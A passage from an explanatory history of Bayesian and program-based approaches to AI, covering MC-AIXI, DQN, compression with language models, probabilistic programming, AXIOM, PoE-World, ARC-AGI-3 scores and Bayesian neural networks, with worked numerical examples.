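*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) replaced both halves of AIXI with approximations that a workstation could run. Hutter co-authored the paper, which appeared in a journal in 2011.

They used context-tree weighting, an algorithm from data compression, for prediction. It turns the agent's experience into a string of bits and predicts each bit from the ones just before it. A hypothesis is a tree of questions, such as "Was the last bit a 1? If not, what about the one before?" Each path ends in an estimate of the probability that the next bit will be 1. If *a* zeros and *b* ones have followed the bits that path describes so far, the estimate is (*b* + ½) / (*a* + *b* + 1).

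There are a great many such trees. Those that look back at most five bits already number 458,330, and the experiments used depths of 32 to 96. The algorithm averages over all of them exactly, and it can do so because the same choice recurs at every point in the tree. Either the earlier bits make no difference from here on, or they do. If P is the probability assigned to the data seen at one point, then

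P = ½ P(ignore earlier bits) + ½ P(after a 0) × P(after a 1)

where the last two terms are calculated in the same way one level deeper. So the work for each new bit grows only in proportion to the depth.

For a tree of depth one, the calculation can be done by hand. Suppose the string is 0101010, with the first bit set aside as context. If the previous bit doesn't matter, the other six bits are treated as one sequence of three ones and three zeros, which has a probability of about 0.005. If it does matter, they are treated as two separate sequences, three ones that each followed a 0 and three zeros that each followed a 1. Each sequence has probability 0.3125, so the probability of both is about 0.098. After six predictions, the hypothesis that the previous bit matters has a posterior of 95%.

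To plan, the agent simulates possible futures using the learned model. It can't try them all, so it builds a search tree gradually. It chooses which action to simulate next based on each action's average reward so far, plus a bonus for actions it has seldom tried. Beyond the edge of the tree, it picks actions at random until it reaches the planning horizon, then uses the total reward to update the averages along the path. During learning, it typically ran 500 simulations for each decision. Computer Go programs were already using this kind of search with great success.

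Veness and colleagues tested the agent on eight small problems and one large one, without telling it the rules. In one of the small problems, a tiger is behind one of two doors and a pot of gold is behind the other. Opening the right door earns 10 points and opening the wrong one loses 100. The agent can also give up 1 point to listen, which reveals the tiger's location with 85% accuracy. After listening once, opening a door earns an average of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 points. After two reports that agree, the probability that they are correct is 97%, and the average rises to about 6.7. The agent had to learn all this from strings of bits. It reached near-optimal play after 25,000 steps of experience, using 25,000 simulations and 10.6 seconds for each decision.

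The other small problems included mazes, noughts and crosses against a random opponent, and a simplified poker game with three cards. The agent matched or beat two earlier learning programs on all eight problems, and came close to optimal play with enough experience and search. On most of them, a cruder planner that compared only the first action did about as well as the tree search. The exception was a version of the tiger problem in which the agent had to listen while sitting and then stand up before opening a door. The tree search averaged 3.97 points per step on that problem, while the cruder planner averaged −0.97.

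The large problem was a version of Pac-Man. The agent moved through a 17-by-17 maze with four ghosts, but at each step it received only 16 bits of information, describing adjacent walls, nearby food and any ghosts in its direct line of sight. The game has about 10⁶⁰ possible states. The agent learned to avoid walls, look for food and run away from ghosts, and its score rose with more experience and more search. It didn't learn to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, when they are vulnerable, and it sometimes behaved erratically in long empty corridors. Nobody knows what an optimal player would score under these conditions, so it is hard to judge how good this was, but it was impressive for a program that started with no knowledge of the game.

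Two limitations turned out to matter a great deal. AIXI's elegant solution to exploration needs a planning horizon too long for the agent to compute, so Veness and colleagues made it act at random instead, nearly always at first and then less and less often. They also warned that it was unrealistic to expect their program to cope with real images or sound. A tree of depth 96 can take in only 96 bits, or twelve grey pixels at eight bits each, and what it learns about one combination of pixels doesn't carry over to a slightly different one.

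### From AIXI to Atari

Shane Legg, who wrote his doctoral thesis on machine intelligence under Hutter, co-founded the London company DeepMind in 2010. Joel Veness and David Silver, who helped write the Pac-Man paper, later worked there too. DeepMind became famous for an agent that learned to play Atari video games from the screen and the score. The company first described the agent in 2013, and all three men co-wrote the full version, which *Nature* published in 2015.

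The agent had very little in common with AIXI. A neural network took in four recent frames of 84 by 84 pixels and, for each joystick action, estimated the total future score after it. Training moved each estimate towards the points just received plus the best estimate for the next screen, which was slightly reduced because those points lay further in the future. This method, Q-learning, dates from 1989. The agent had no model of the game, no posterior over hypotheses and no planning. It explored by occasionally choosing actions at random.

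The agent reached more than 75% of a professional tester's score on 29 of 49 games. On Ms. Pac-Man it got only about 13% of the way from random play to the tester's level, perhaps because the game rewards planning ahead, which the agent couldn't do. But unlike the context trees, it could learn from pictures.

AIXI may have influenced DeepMind less directly. It defines intelligence as the ability to earn reward in many different environments, and having one program play 49 games is a fairly natural test of that idea. Tree search also returned, guided by neural networks, in AlphaGo, the Go program whose development Silver led. So the planning half of the 2009 agent fared better than the Bayesian half, though it originally came from computer Go and would have been available without AIXI.

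### Prediction as compression

Some theorists still treated Solomonoff induction as a specification that a general system would have to meet. *The Foundations of Deep Learning with a Path Towards General Intelligence* (Özkural, 2018) lists requirements that include inference by Bayes' law and a prior that favours short programs. Özkural found that deep learning typically lacked a principle of induction, though he saw one implicit in it. He thought evolving networks might displace deep learning's methods altogether. Soon afterwards, language models trained by gradient descent became much more general, and several of AIXI's theorists began to use the old theory to explain them.

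Data compression links language models to Solomonoff's prior. If a model gives the next symbol a probability p, a technique called arithmetic coding can store that symbol in about −log₂ p bits. A symbol with probability ½ takes one bit, and one with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. A language model's training error is the total of these lengths, so training it to predict text is the same as training it to compress text. Solomonoff's prior is the ideal case. It gives every string x a probability of at least 2^(−K), where K is now the length of the shortest program for x, so arithmetic coding with this prior can store x in about K bits or fewer.

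In *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), Grégoire Delétang and colleagues at DeepMind, including Hutter and Veness, used language models as compressors in this way. They divided a gigabyte each of text, images and speech into pieces of 2,048 bytes. Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion weights trained mainly on text, compressed the images to 43.4% of their original size and the speech to 16.4%. PNG, a standard image format, reduced the images to 58.5%, and FLAC, an audio format, reduced the speech to 30.3%. Chinchilla could evidently pick up patterns in data quite different from text as it went along.

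These figures leave out the size of the model. At two bytes per weight, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, far more than the data it was compressing. This matters because Solomonoff's theory gives longer hypotheses lower prior probability. In *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers* (2024), David Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues trained much smaller models on 165 gigabytes of data and counted the weights as part of the compressed file. Their best result for sound was 49%, against 54% for FLAC on the same data. But these small models generally did poorly on kinds of data missing from their training, so they didn't reproduce the large model's most striking ability.

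In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues, again including Hutter and Veness, tried to approach the ideal more directly. They generated random programs for a small universal machine, ran each for a limited time and trained neural networks to predict the output. If the programs are generated by coin tosses, the best possible predictor of their output approaches Solomonoff's as the time limit increases. This is an extreme case of training networks on samples from a prior, with all programs as the hypotheses.

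They also trained networks on sequences from random context trees, where context-tree weighting gives the exact Bayesian answer, and the best networks came close to it. For the random programs nobody can compute the exact answer, so the evidence is weaker. Larger networks predicted better, and networks trained only on random programs did fairly well on other kinds of sequence. Peter Bloem reported in *Universal Pre-training by Iterated Random Computation* (2025) that networks first trained on similar randomly computed data learned faster and generalised better when he then trained them on real data.

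This work makes the standard reading more plausible for prediction, but it all came after the transformer was designed, and nobody used Solomonoff's theory to design it. A theory can correctly describe the goal of training and still be little help in finding an architecture that achieves it.

### The choice of machine

Every weight in the theory depends on which universal machine runs the programs, because a program that is short on one machine may be long on another. This has a limited effect on prediction. Any universal machine can simulate any other using a translation program, so changing the machine increases K by at most the length of that program. Jan Leike points out in his thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), that the number of wrong predictions for a computable sequence therefore changes only by a constant.

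Hutter wrote in 2003 that AIXI, too, depended only slightly on the machine. He and Leike showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that this was wrong. In the example of the box with two buttons, suppose a different machine gives the shortest code, 0, to the program in which B breaks the box. The program in which B pays nothing now has the code 10, and the one in which B pays 3 coins has the code 110. With n presses left, pressing A throughout is worth 0.875n, while trying B first is worth only 0.625n − 0.25. The agent therefore always presses A, however many presses it has left. A pays one coin under all three programs, so the agent learns nothing by pressing it and will never find out if B really pays 3 coins.

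A predictor with a bad prior sees its mistakes and recovers, but an agent with one may avoid the actions that would correct it. Leike and Hutter constructed universal priors that make AIXI misbehave drastically in ways like this. They also considered Legg and Hutter's earlier measure of intelligence, which is an agent's average reward over all computable environments, weighted toward simpler ones. Both AIXI's prior and this measure depend on a choice of universal Turing machine. With a suitable choice of a different machine for the measure, AIXI scores close to the minimum, and any computable policy can score close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that this undermines all existing optimality results for AIXI.

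Nobody has a satisfactory definition of a "natural" machine, which weakens the objection that these machines are contrived and a sensible researcher would pick a natural one. One possible definition would require a short translator to and from some reference machine, but Leike notes in his thesis that this only moves the problem to the choice of the reference machine.

Another reply is to give the agent plenty of experience before it has to make decisions. Hutter had suggested presenting background knowledge in the first few steps, and showing the agent what B does would help here. Random exploration would also work in this case, but it would eventually break a box that really was fragile, so no amount of exploration is right for both boxes. Some knowledge of the world has to come from outside the theory, through either the prior or a demonstration.

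### Can a short theory be enough?

Legg had found a different problem in 2006. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, he proved that no simple program can learn to predict every sequence up to some high level of complexity, even with unlimited computing power and data.

The proof uses a program that contains any computable predictor p for sequences of zeros and ones. The program runs p on the sequence so far, prints the opposite of the symbol p predicts, and repeats. p is therefore wrong at every step of the sequence the program prints. Because the program consists of p and a few extra instructions, the sequence is hardly more complex than p. So a predictor that can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to n bits must itself have a complexity of roughly n bits or more.

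Solomonoff's predictor is exempt from the theorem because it isn't computable, so no program can run it and print the opposite of what it predicts. Any working approximation is subject to the theorem, which weakens the hope that somebody could turn a page of mathematics into an equally short program that learns everything.

The theorem is only a limited obstacle, though, because it concerns predictors that can learn *every* sequence up to a given complexity. Legg also showed that a simple predictor can learn some sequences vastly more complex than itself. The sequence that defeats a predictor p is unusual because printing it requires running p at every step, which takes at least as much computation as p uses. For example, AIXItl has a very short program, yet it rivals every agent within its limits whose performance can be proved. Legg's construction defeats it with a sequence that is simple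 to describe but takes an enormous time to compute. The weather and English prose are complicated, but they aren't constructed to contradict a particular program's predictions.

Modern language models fit Legg's result fairly well. The trained model is extremely complex, with up to trillions of weights, but the program that trains it is short, and nearly all of the complexity comes from the training data. Hutter's remark about computational questions therefore left out a large part of the problem, which was where a machine would get its knowledge of this particular world.

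A short paper can help people build a powerful predictor even though, by Legg's theorem, it can't contain one. The paper that introduced the transformer was short, but other people already had the text and hardware needed to train language models with it. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a theoretical result is safe to publish.

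## Probabilistic programs, from handwritten characters to new games

Nobody can run AIXI, because its hypotheses are all possible programs. In probabilistic programming, which Ghahramani thought could prove revolutionary, the researcher writes a single program, and the computer infers only the random choices made inside it.

### Working backwards from the output

Suppose a man puts out food for a stray cat every night and begins to suspect that he is feeding several. He sets up a camera that photographs one visitor a night. Before looking at the pictures, he writes down how he thinks they come about:

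```
cats = 1
while a coin toss gives heads:
    cats = cats + 1

repeat for 3 nights:
    visitor = a random number from 1 to cats
    photograph that cat
```

The first three lines are his prior, which gives a probability of 1/2 to one cat, 1/4 to two, 1/8 to three, and so on without an upper limit. The other lines encode the assumption that every cat is equally likely to turn up on any night.

The photographs show the same cat on the first two nights and a different one on the third. If there are *k* cats, the second visitor matches the first with probability 1/*k*, and the third differs from them with probability (*k* − 1)/*k*. The product is 0 for one cat, 0.25 for two and 0.222 for three. Multiplying by the priors gives 0, 0.0625 and 0.0278, and the total over all values of *k* is 0.111. So the posterior probability is 56% for two cats, 25% for three and 19% for more than three.

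The simple sampling that works for small Bayesian networks gives the same answer here. Of 10,000 runs of the program, about 1,100 will produce the right pattern, and about 625 of those will have two cats. But hardly any runs will match with thirty photographs instead of three.

Many inference engines instead use Markov chain Monte Carlo, which starts with one run that fits and keeps changing it slightly. Each number of cats has a score, which is its prior times the probability of the photographs. Suppose the current run has two cats. The engine proposes one more or one fewer, with equal probability. It always rejects one cat, because that score is zero. Three cats score 0.0278 against 0.0625 for two, so it accepts that change with probability 0.0278 / 0.0625, or about 0.44. It always accepts a change from three back to two, because the score rises. After many steps, the share of time the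 engine has spent on each number approaches that number's posterior probability. The engine only compares two scores at a time, so it never needs the total of 0.111, which is the hardest part to compute in realistic models.

A Bayesian network would need a fixed list of cats, while the loop in this program allows for any number. The same engine would also run if the man replaced the cats with diseases or pen strokes, though it might take far too long. Making small changes to an explanation works badly when the good explanations differ in many choices at once and the explanations in between fit poorly.

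### Knowledge as a library of programs

Joshua Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, thought human knowledge is rather like a library of such programs. So did several researchers who had worked with him, among them Noah Goodman, Vikash Mansinghka and Brenden Lake. In 2008 Goodman, Mansinghka, Tenenbaum and others introduced Church, a programming language for writing models like the one above. In the following years, they and their colleagues argued that machines would need such models to learn and think as people do.

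Their argument starts from how much people learn from a single example. Someone who sees one unfamiliar two-wheeled vehicle can recognise another of the same kind, point out its parts, draw a variation and imagine a related vehicle. A network trained to label pictures can only do the recognising, and in 2015 it usually needed tens or hundreds of pictures to learn how. A program that builds the vehicle out of parts could in principle do all four.

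In 2013 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds speculative research for the US military, started a programme of about four years to make probabilistic programming practical. A new probabilistic model often needed its own inference algorithm, which few people could write. DARPA wanted general engines to take over that work, much as compilers had freed programmers from writing machine code. The goal was sensible, but a general inference engine can't always be as fast and reliable as a compiler, since exact inference is NP-hard even for Bayesian networks. Statisticians now routinely use probabilistic programming languages such as Stan, but nobody has built a general reasoner with one.

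### Learning a character from one example

In December 2015, Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum tested the approach on handwriting in *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction*. They collected a dataset, Omniglot, of 1,623 characters from 50 writing systems, recording pen movements as well as finished images. Their model, Bayesian Program Learning (BPL), is a probabilistic program that writes characters.

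BPL first chooses how many strokes the character has. It builds each stroke from a library of short movements, where each movement affects the probability of the next. It then decides where the stroke begins, which may be on its own, at the start or end of an earlier stroke, or somewhere along it. The result is a type of character, such as the letter A. To produce one particular handwritten A, BPL makes the movements with some random wobble, shifts and stretches the result, and simulates ink on paper. If ψ is the type, θ one drawing of it and I the image, then

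P(ψ, θ, I) = P(ψ) P(θ | ψ) P(I | θ)

Lake and his co-authors estimated these probabilities from 964 characters in 30 alphabets, and tested BPL on alphabets it had not seen.

To learn a new character, BPL runs the program backwards, inferring strokes from the image. There are too many possible stroke sequences to try them all, so a fast procedure first proposes plausible ways of tracing the image. BPL then adjusts the most promising ones and keeps a handful. To judge whether a second image shows the same character, it refits each one to that image and calculates the probability of the second image given the first. This probability is another posterior predictive, with strokes in place of the workshop owner's fault rates.

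In the one-shot test, a person or program saw one image of a new character and had to find another example of it among 20 characters from the same alphabet. Random guessing would be wrong 95% of the time. People were wrong 4.5% of the time and BPL 3.3%. The error rate was 13.5% for an ordinary convolutional network, the type that had won the ImageNet competition, and 8.0% for a network designed for one-shot comparisons.

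Lake and colleagues also tested BPL with parts removed. Its error rate rose to 11.0% when it couldn't use what it had learned from other alphabets about how much drawings of the same character vary, and to 14.0% when it had to draw each character as a single stroke. With only five alphabets to learn from instead of 30, the full version still had an error rate of only about 4%, compared with about 23% for the ordinary network.

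BPL could also create characters. Judges saw nine new drawings of a character by people and nine by BPL, and identified the machine's set 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They did about as badly when BPL invented new characters in the style of a foreign alphabet, and somewhat better, at 59%, when they could watch the characters being drawn.

These results were impressive, but the comparison slightly favored BPL, which learned from recorded pen movements as well as images, while the networks learned from images alone. More importantly, BPL's designers built in the knowledge that characters consist of strokes. They suggested that similar programs could capture spoken words, tools, furniture and even intuitive physics, but someone would have to write a separate account of how the parts fit together in each case, which was also the difficulty with Bayesian networks.

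Lake and colleagues credited BPL's success to building concepts from reusable parts, modeling the process that produces the data, and using experience with old concepts to learn new ones faster. They did not claim that only probabilistic programs could pass such tests, and they thought neural networks might do so by adopting the same principles.

### How the lead shrank

*The Omniglot challenge* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2019) reviewed what other researchers had done with the data. Many had tried meta-learning, in which a network practises on thousands of small one-shot tests to become good at that kind of test. Most of the low error rates they published came from an easier version, in which the 20 characters came from different alphabets and the network had many more characters to practise on. One popular network had an error rate of 4.0% on the easier version. Its error rate was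 13.7% when Lake and his co-authors retrained it on the original version, and about 30% when they trained it on five alphabets.

One network did beat both BPL and the human volunteers on characters from a single alphabet, with an error rate of 1.5%. Its developers had rotated every training character by 90, 180 and 270 degrees and treated each result as a new character, which quadrupled the number of training characters. They also stretched and shifted the images. Lake and colleagues objected that most people know only one or a few alphabets, so a system that needs thousands of characters doesn't learn as people do.

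That is a good objection to the network as a theory of human learning, but a poor one if the question is how engineers will build capable machines, because rotating a picture takes very little computing. BPL did keep its lead under the original conditions for some time. *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* (2021) says it had held the best result on the hardest version of the test without such additions. Lake and colleagues also pointed out that no later system had attempted all five Omniglot tasks, which include drawing and inventing characters. By 2019, though, the networks' main weakness was that they needed more data, and engineers were getting very good at supplying it.

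Lake then moved some way towards neural methods. He and the linguist Marco Baroni had shown in 2018 that networks trained on simple commands often failed to combine familiar words in new ways. Their 2023 paper in *Nature*, *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, reported a way to train networks to make such combinations.

Suppose "dax" means a red dot and "dax fep" means three red dots. A person who then learns that "wif" means a green dot will know that "wif fep" means three green dots. Lake and Baroni gave a transformer a long series of puzzles like this, each with its own made-up words and rules. Because the meanings kept changing, the network had to work out the rules from a few examples each time rather than memorise them. Afterwards it solved new puzzles about as well as people, who got roughly four in five right. Lake and Baroni had also trained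 it to make some of the same mistakes as people.

The network had no built-in grammar and kept no posterior over possible rules. It learned to combine parts through practice, whereas BPL's designers had written that ability into the program. It still had trouble with kinds of generalisation it hadn't practised, such as producing longer sequences. The result supports the view that compositionality matters, but undermines the idea that people have to build it in. The method is closely related to amortised inference, where a network learns to output approximate posteriors directly.

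### A Bayesian agent with 10,000 moves

Video games seemed a more promising place to defend explicit models. According to Lake and colleagues, the Atari agents of 2015 typically played each game for about 900 hours, while a person can learn one in minutes. So even after neural networks had mastered the games, one could still argue for probabilistic models as a way to learn them quickly.

*AXIOM* (2025), a paper from researchers at the company Verses and several universities, makes this case using active inference. This theory, from the neuroscientist Karl Friston, describes an agent that keeps a probabilistic model of its surroundings and chooses actions both to bring about what it prefers and to learn what it doesn't yet know.

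The AXIOM agent works directly from pixels. It groups them into objects, treating each as a blob with a position, colour and size, and then sorts the objects into types. It describes motion with a set of simple rules shared by all objects, such as falling or sliding left. It learns when each rule applies and when a reward follows, based on the object's type, the player's action and the nearest other object. For example, it might learn that a ball near a paddle switches from falling to rising.

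AXIOM updates approximate posteriors after every frame, without gradients. When none of its existing categories predicts a new observation well enough, it adds another. Every 500 frames it tries merging categories and keeps the mergers that help. Merging lets it generalize from a few separate misses to the rule that it loses points whenever the ball reaches the bottom of the screen. To choose a move, it simulates possible futures and prefers those with high expected reward and high expected information.

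Its developers tested it on ten simple games they had designed, with 10,000 steps in each. They compared it with BBF and DreamerV3, two gradient-trained agents that learn unusually quickly. AXIOM's average score was higher than both of theirs in six games and tied with the better one in two. In Hunt, for example, AXIOM scored 206, while BBF scored 4 and DreamerV3 scored 6. In the other two games, Cross and Drive, it did worse than both, although the text of *AXIOM* claims that it was at least on par in every game.

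The search for information was the part of AXIOM most specific to active inference. A version without it had a higher average score than the full version in eight of the ten games, though many of the differences were small. According to *AXIOM*, the search can lead the agent into situations that are informative but lose points. What the agent learns there might raise its score in a longer test, but these results don't show that it does.

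AXIOM is also small, with at most 1.6 million parameters compared with 420 million for DreamerV3. It updates its model in 18 milliseconds per step, but planning takes another 252 to 534 milliseconds. BBF doesn't plan and takes 135 milliseconds in all, so AXIOM reduces the amount of experience needed more than it reduces computing time.

The test suited AXIOM well. The games consist of plainly coloured shapes that mostly follow smooth paths and occasionally collide, and the agent's designers built exactly these assumptions into it. They acknowledge this, and leave harder games such as Atari and Minecraft to future work. Their results are good evidence that correct assumptions about objects make learning faster, but much weaker evidence that anyone can supply such assumptions for the world in general.

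### Hundreds of small programs

Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, had a language model supply them. It looks at short stretches of play and writes small Python programs, each describing one regularity, such as "if the player touches a skull, the player dies". A game may need hundreds of these "experts", and PoE-World combines their predictions by multiplying them:

P(next) ∝ P₁(next)^θ₁ × P₂(next)^θ₂ × …

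The weight θ sets how much an expert counts. Suppose the player can move left, stay still or move right. One expert encodes the rule that pressing the left key moves the player left, and gives the three outcomes probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Another encodes the rule that walls stop the player, and gives 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. If the first has a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 2, the products are 0.8 × 0.1² = 0.008, 0.1 × 0.8² = 0.064 and 0.1 × 0.1² = 0.001. Dividing by their total gives an 88% chance that the player stays still. An expert with nothing to predict gives every outcome the same probability, which cancels out in the division.

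The system uses a gradient method to find the weights that best fit the observed play, then deletes experts with very low weights. Like Google's PHIL, it keeps one best value for each weight. It also doesn't keep a posterior over different programs, so it is less Bayesian than AXIOM.

Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested PoE-World on two Atari games. One of them, Montezuma's Revenge, is notoriously hard because a player must cross a room full of hazards before earning any points. PoE-World reached the first key and scored 100 points after a demonstration of under a minute, which earned no points, and at most 3,000 steps of practice. PPO, a common gradient-trained method, scored nothing after 20 million steps, and a language model that chose the moves directly also scored nothing. The planner was unreliable, succeeding in five of nine tries, but PoE-World also reached the key in a rearranged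 version of the game that it had not encountered before.

In Pong, where the first player to reach 21 points wins, PoE-World lost by about 12 points. PPO lost by 21 after 100,000 steps but won by 17 after 20 million. PoE-World therefore learned faster than PPO but never learned to play well.

PoE-World also had the advantage of receiving a list of objects and their positions instead of pixels. Its developers had to repair the object detector by hand for each game, and they chose only two games because doing this for the whole Atari collection was impractical. PoE-World was also given a demonstration, while PPO was not. The comparison with WorldCoder, an earlier system in which a language model writes one large program, is fairer because both systems received the same demonstrations. WorldCoder scored no points in Montezuma's Revenge. Its program had fewer than 100 lines, compared with more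 than 4,000 for PoE-World's, and it wrongly predicted that the player could fly.

### ARC-AGI-3

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that designs tests of general intelligence, released a collection of games meant to be new to every player. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games in which a player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can use a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The games involve objects, simple geometry and basic physics, but no words or familiar symbols. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only those that at least two of them could finish.

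The score measures how many moves the player needs. If a typical successful person needs *h* moves for a level and the AI needs *a*, the AI gets (*h*/*a*)² of the credit, with a cap for levels it finishes in fewer moves than the person. Taking twice as many moves earns 25%, and taking ten times as many earns 1%. Later levels count for more. The amount of computation a model uses on each move doesn't affect the score.

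At the release, the best model scored 0.50%. *ARC-AGI-3* argued that AI reasoning remained tied to the knowledge in a model's training, and that highly efficient adaptation was still well out of reach. This was about the best evidence that defenders of explicit models could have hoped for, but it didn't last. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported 30.2% in July, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two much higher scores in September:

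| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | 0.50% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |

A harness is the software between the model and the game. It shows the model each new grid, passes the model's move to the game and determines what the model can see from earlier turns. With the Standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes in its replies. With the Provider Adapter harness, it also keeps its private reasoning from earlier moves, and when the record gets too long, a summary replaces the older parts.

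OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had pointed out the difference in July. OpenAI found that its model had to work out the game afresh on every move, and that it lost the oldest moves once the record reached 175,000 characters. Turning on the two memory features raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score 48%. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it avoids company-specific settings to keep the comparison between models fair.

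### Which comparisons are fair

Both sides have a point, because the two harnesses measure different things. The Standard scores, which rose from 0.50% to 62.7% in about six months, are the right ones for comparing models from different companies. Many reports instead compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, and TNW admits in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage did this too. That comparison mixes the improvement in the model with the effect of the memory features. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 100.00% for GPT-6.2 and 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon in November 2026, but these scores need the same care because ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* includes runs with either harness.

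The Provider Adapter score is more informative about whether a gradient-trained system can learn an unfamiliar game quickly. The adapter only restores memory. Human testers also remembered what they had been thinking a move earlier, and AXIOM keeps its model of the game from one step to the next. By contrast, some harnesses contain strategies that a person wrote for particular games. *ARC-AGI-3* describes one that raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and left it at 0% on another.

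With the adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected even an AI that could solve the games to need far more exploration than a person, and acknowledged that this was wrong for frontier models. But the 99.9% run cost $18,817, or roughly $340 a game, while human testers received about $13 per game attempted.

Some of the rise may have come from training on similar games, though nobody outside the companies can tell how much. *ARC-AGI-3* says that earlier ARC tests probably lost some of their value because models had trained on many similar puzzles. A company could likewise generate thousands of games resembling the public ones, although the advantage would be limited because the private games differ considerably from those. The games are also fully predictable and have fixed goals, so they barely test reasoning under uncertainty, where probabilistic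 methods should help most.

These scores cannot be fairly compared with those of AXIOM or PoE-World, two systems from 2025 that played different games. A step in AXIOM's games is a single video frame, while a move in ARC-AGI-3 is a considered turn. A fair test would give all the systems the same new games, with the same inputs and number of moves.

Even then, people would disagree about what counts as experience. AXIOM starts each game with only what its designers built in, while Astra starts with everything it learned from an enormous amount of text and other training. AXIOM needs vastly less data if all of that counts, but it may well have lost its advantage if only experience with the new game counts. Counting everything is more relevant to how children learn, or to a robot with a small processor. Counting only the new game is more relevant to forecasting general AI, because a company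 pays for the initial training once and can then use the model for any number of new tasks.

### Language models that write the programs

Some defenders of probabilistic programs no longer see language models as rivals. In 2023 Lionel Wong, working with Goodman, Mansinghka, Tenenbaum and others, proposed using a language model to translate an English description of a situation into a probabilistic program, and an inference engine to do the reasoning. The man with the cats could describe his camera and his photographs in a sentence or two, and the language model would write the code.

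This would remove the most persistent obstacle, the need for people to design every model by hand. A language model already contains some information about printers, cats and handwriting, and can write a new model as a program in seconds. A person could then read the program and object to its assumptions, which is much harder with the weights of a neural network. The engine would also apply the rules of probability consistently, whereas a language model may answer the same question differently when it is reworded.

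PoE-World is encouraging because a language model that wrote programs did much better than one that chose the moves itself. But Piriyakulkij and colleagues found that the language model did much better when asked for ordinary programs than for probabilistic ones, presumably because its training data contained far more ordinary programs. Their system adds the probabilities afterwards by spreading noise around each prediction. The hybrid also has an old weakness, which is that if the language model leaves out the true explanation, the engine will calculate a precise posterior over the wrong ones.

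Frontier models have begun to write explicit models without being told to. The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 5 translated ARC-AGI-3 games into algebra. Astra noted positions and planned moves in a compact code, such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". In a separate experiment, ARC Prize let Astra write and run programs. In a maze with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict the patrols, and used a fourth to check its predictions against what happened.

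This partly vindicates Tenenbaum and his colleagues, who had argued that a good learner combines parts into a model of how a situation works. These systems did that, but engineers had not built them as probabilistic reasoners, and the models the systems wrote had little to do with probability. The prediction was more accurate about what a capable learner would do than about how people would build one.

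It remains unclear how much an inference engine would add to a language model that can already write and run code. One could test this by having the same model play new games that involve dice, hidden cards or unreliable information, both with and without the engine. The engine would be of little use in a game without chance.

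## Bayesian neural networks and why large models did without them

When a language model writes probabilistic programs, a separate engine computes the probabilities. In the 1990s David MacKay and Radford Neal proposed combining neural networks and Bayesian inference more closely, by applying Bayes' rule to the network's weights. MacKay developed his version in a 1992 doctoral thesis at Caltech, and Neal published a book on his in 1996. In both versions, training produces a probability distribution over all possible settings of the weights instead of a single setting.

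### Averaging over the weights

Suppose the owner of an inland café wants to predict whether she will sell out of ice cream. She uses about the smallest network possible, with a single weight w. For a day with x more hours of sunshine than usual, it gives the probability of selling out as

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−wx))

If w is positive, sunshine helps her sales, and if it is negative, sunshine hurts them because her customers go to the beach. She doesn't know which is true, so her prior for w is a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Then she has three days with one extra hour of sunshine each, and sells out on all of them.

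The most probable value of w is now 0.88. With that weight, the network gives a 97% probability of selling out tomorrow, when four extra hours of sun are forecast. But the posterior still gives a 12% chance that w is negative, and she has never seen a day that sunny. Averaging the predictions over the whole posterior gives 84%, which seems more sensible after three days of data.

A Bayesian neural network does the same with all its weights at once:

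p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

Here w stands for a complete setting of the weights, D for the training data and y for the possible answers to a new input x. This is the posterior predictive again, with networks as the hypotheses. In *How do we build a general intelligence?*, Wilson (2024) treats ordinary training as the special case in which a single setting gets all the probability. He thinks neural networks are ideal for averaging over settings, because many different settings solve the same problem well.

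The individual predictions behind the average can also show why it is uncertain. If every plausible setting gives a 50% chance of rain, the weather may simply be unpredictable. If half of them give 95% and the other half give 5%, the network needs more data. A single network may output 50% in both cases, which is little help to a chemist deciding which experiment to run next.

### Why the integral is out of reach

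The café owner can get a good answer by trying 20 values of w. With 20 values for each weight, two weights would require 400 combinations, ten about 10¹³, and a hundred about 10¹³⁰. DeepSeek-V4 has 1.6 trillion weights. No formula gives the integral directly either, because a network's output depends on its weights in a complicated way.

Random sampling avoids the grid. Averaging the predictions of settings drawn from the posterior approximates the integral, and a few hundred settings may be enough even for a large network. But drawing them is difficult, because nearly all settings fit the data terribly and the good ones lie in thin, curved regions that a program has to find and then explore. Checking one setting exactly also means running the network on all the training data.

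### Three approximations

MacKay used the Laplace approximation. The program first finds a good setting of the weights by ordinary training, then measures how steeply the posterior falls away from it in each direction. It replaces the posterior with a bell curve that has the same peak and curvature. For the café, this curve has a standard deviation of 0.79, and averaging over it also gives 84%.

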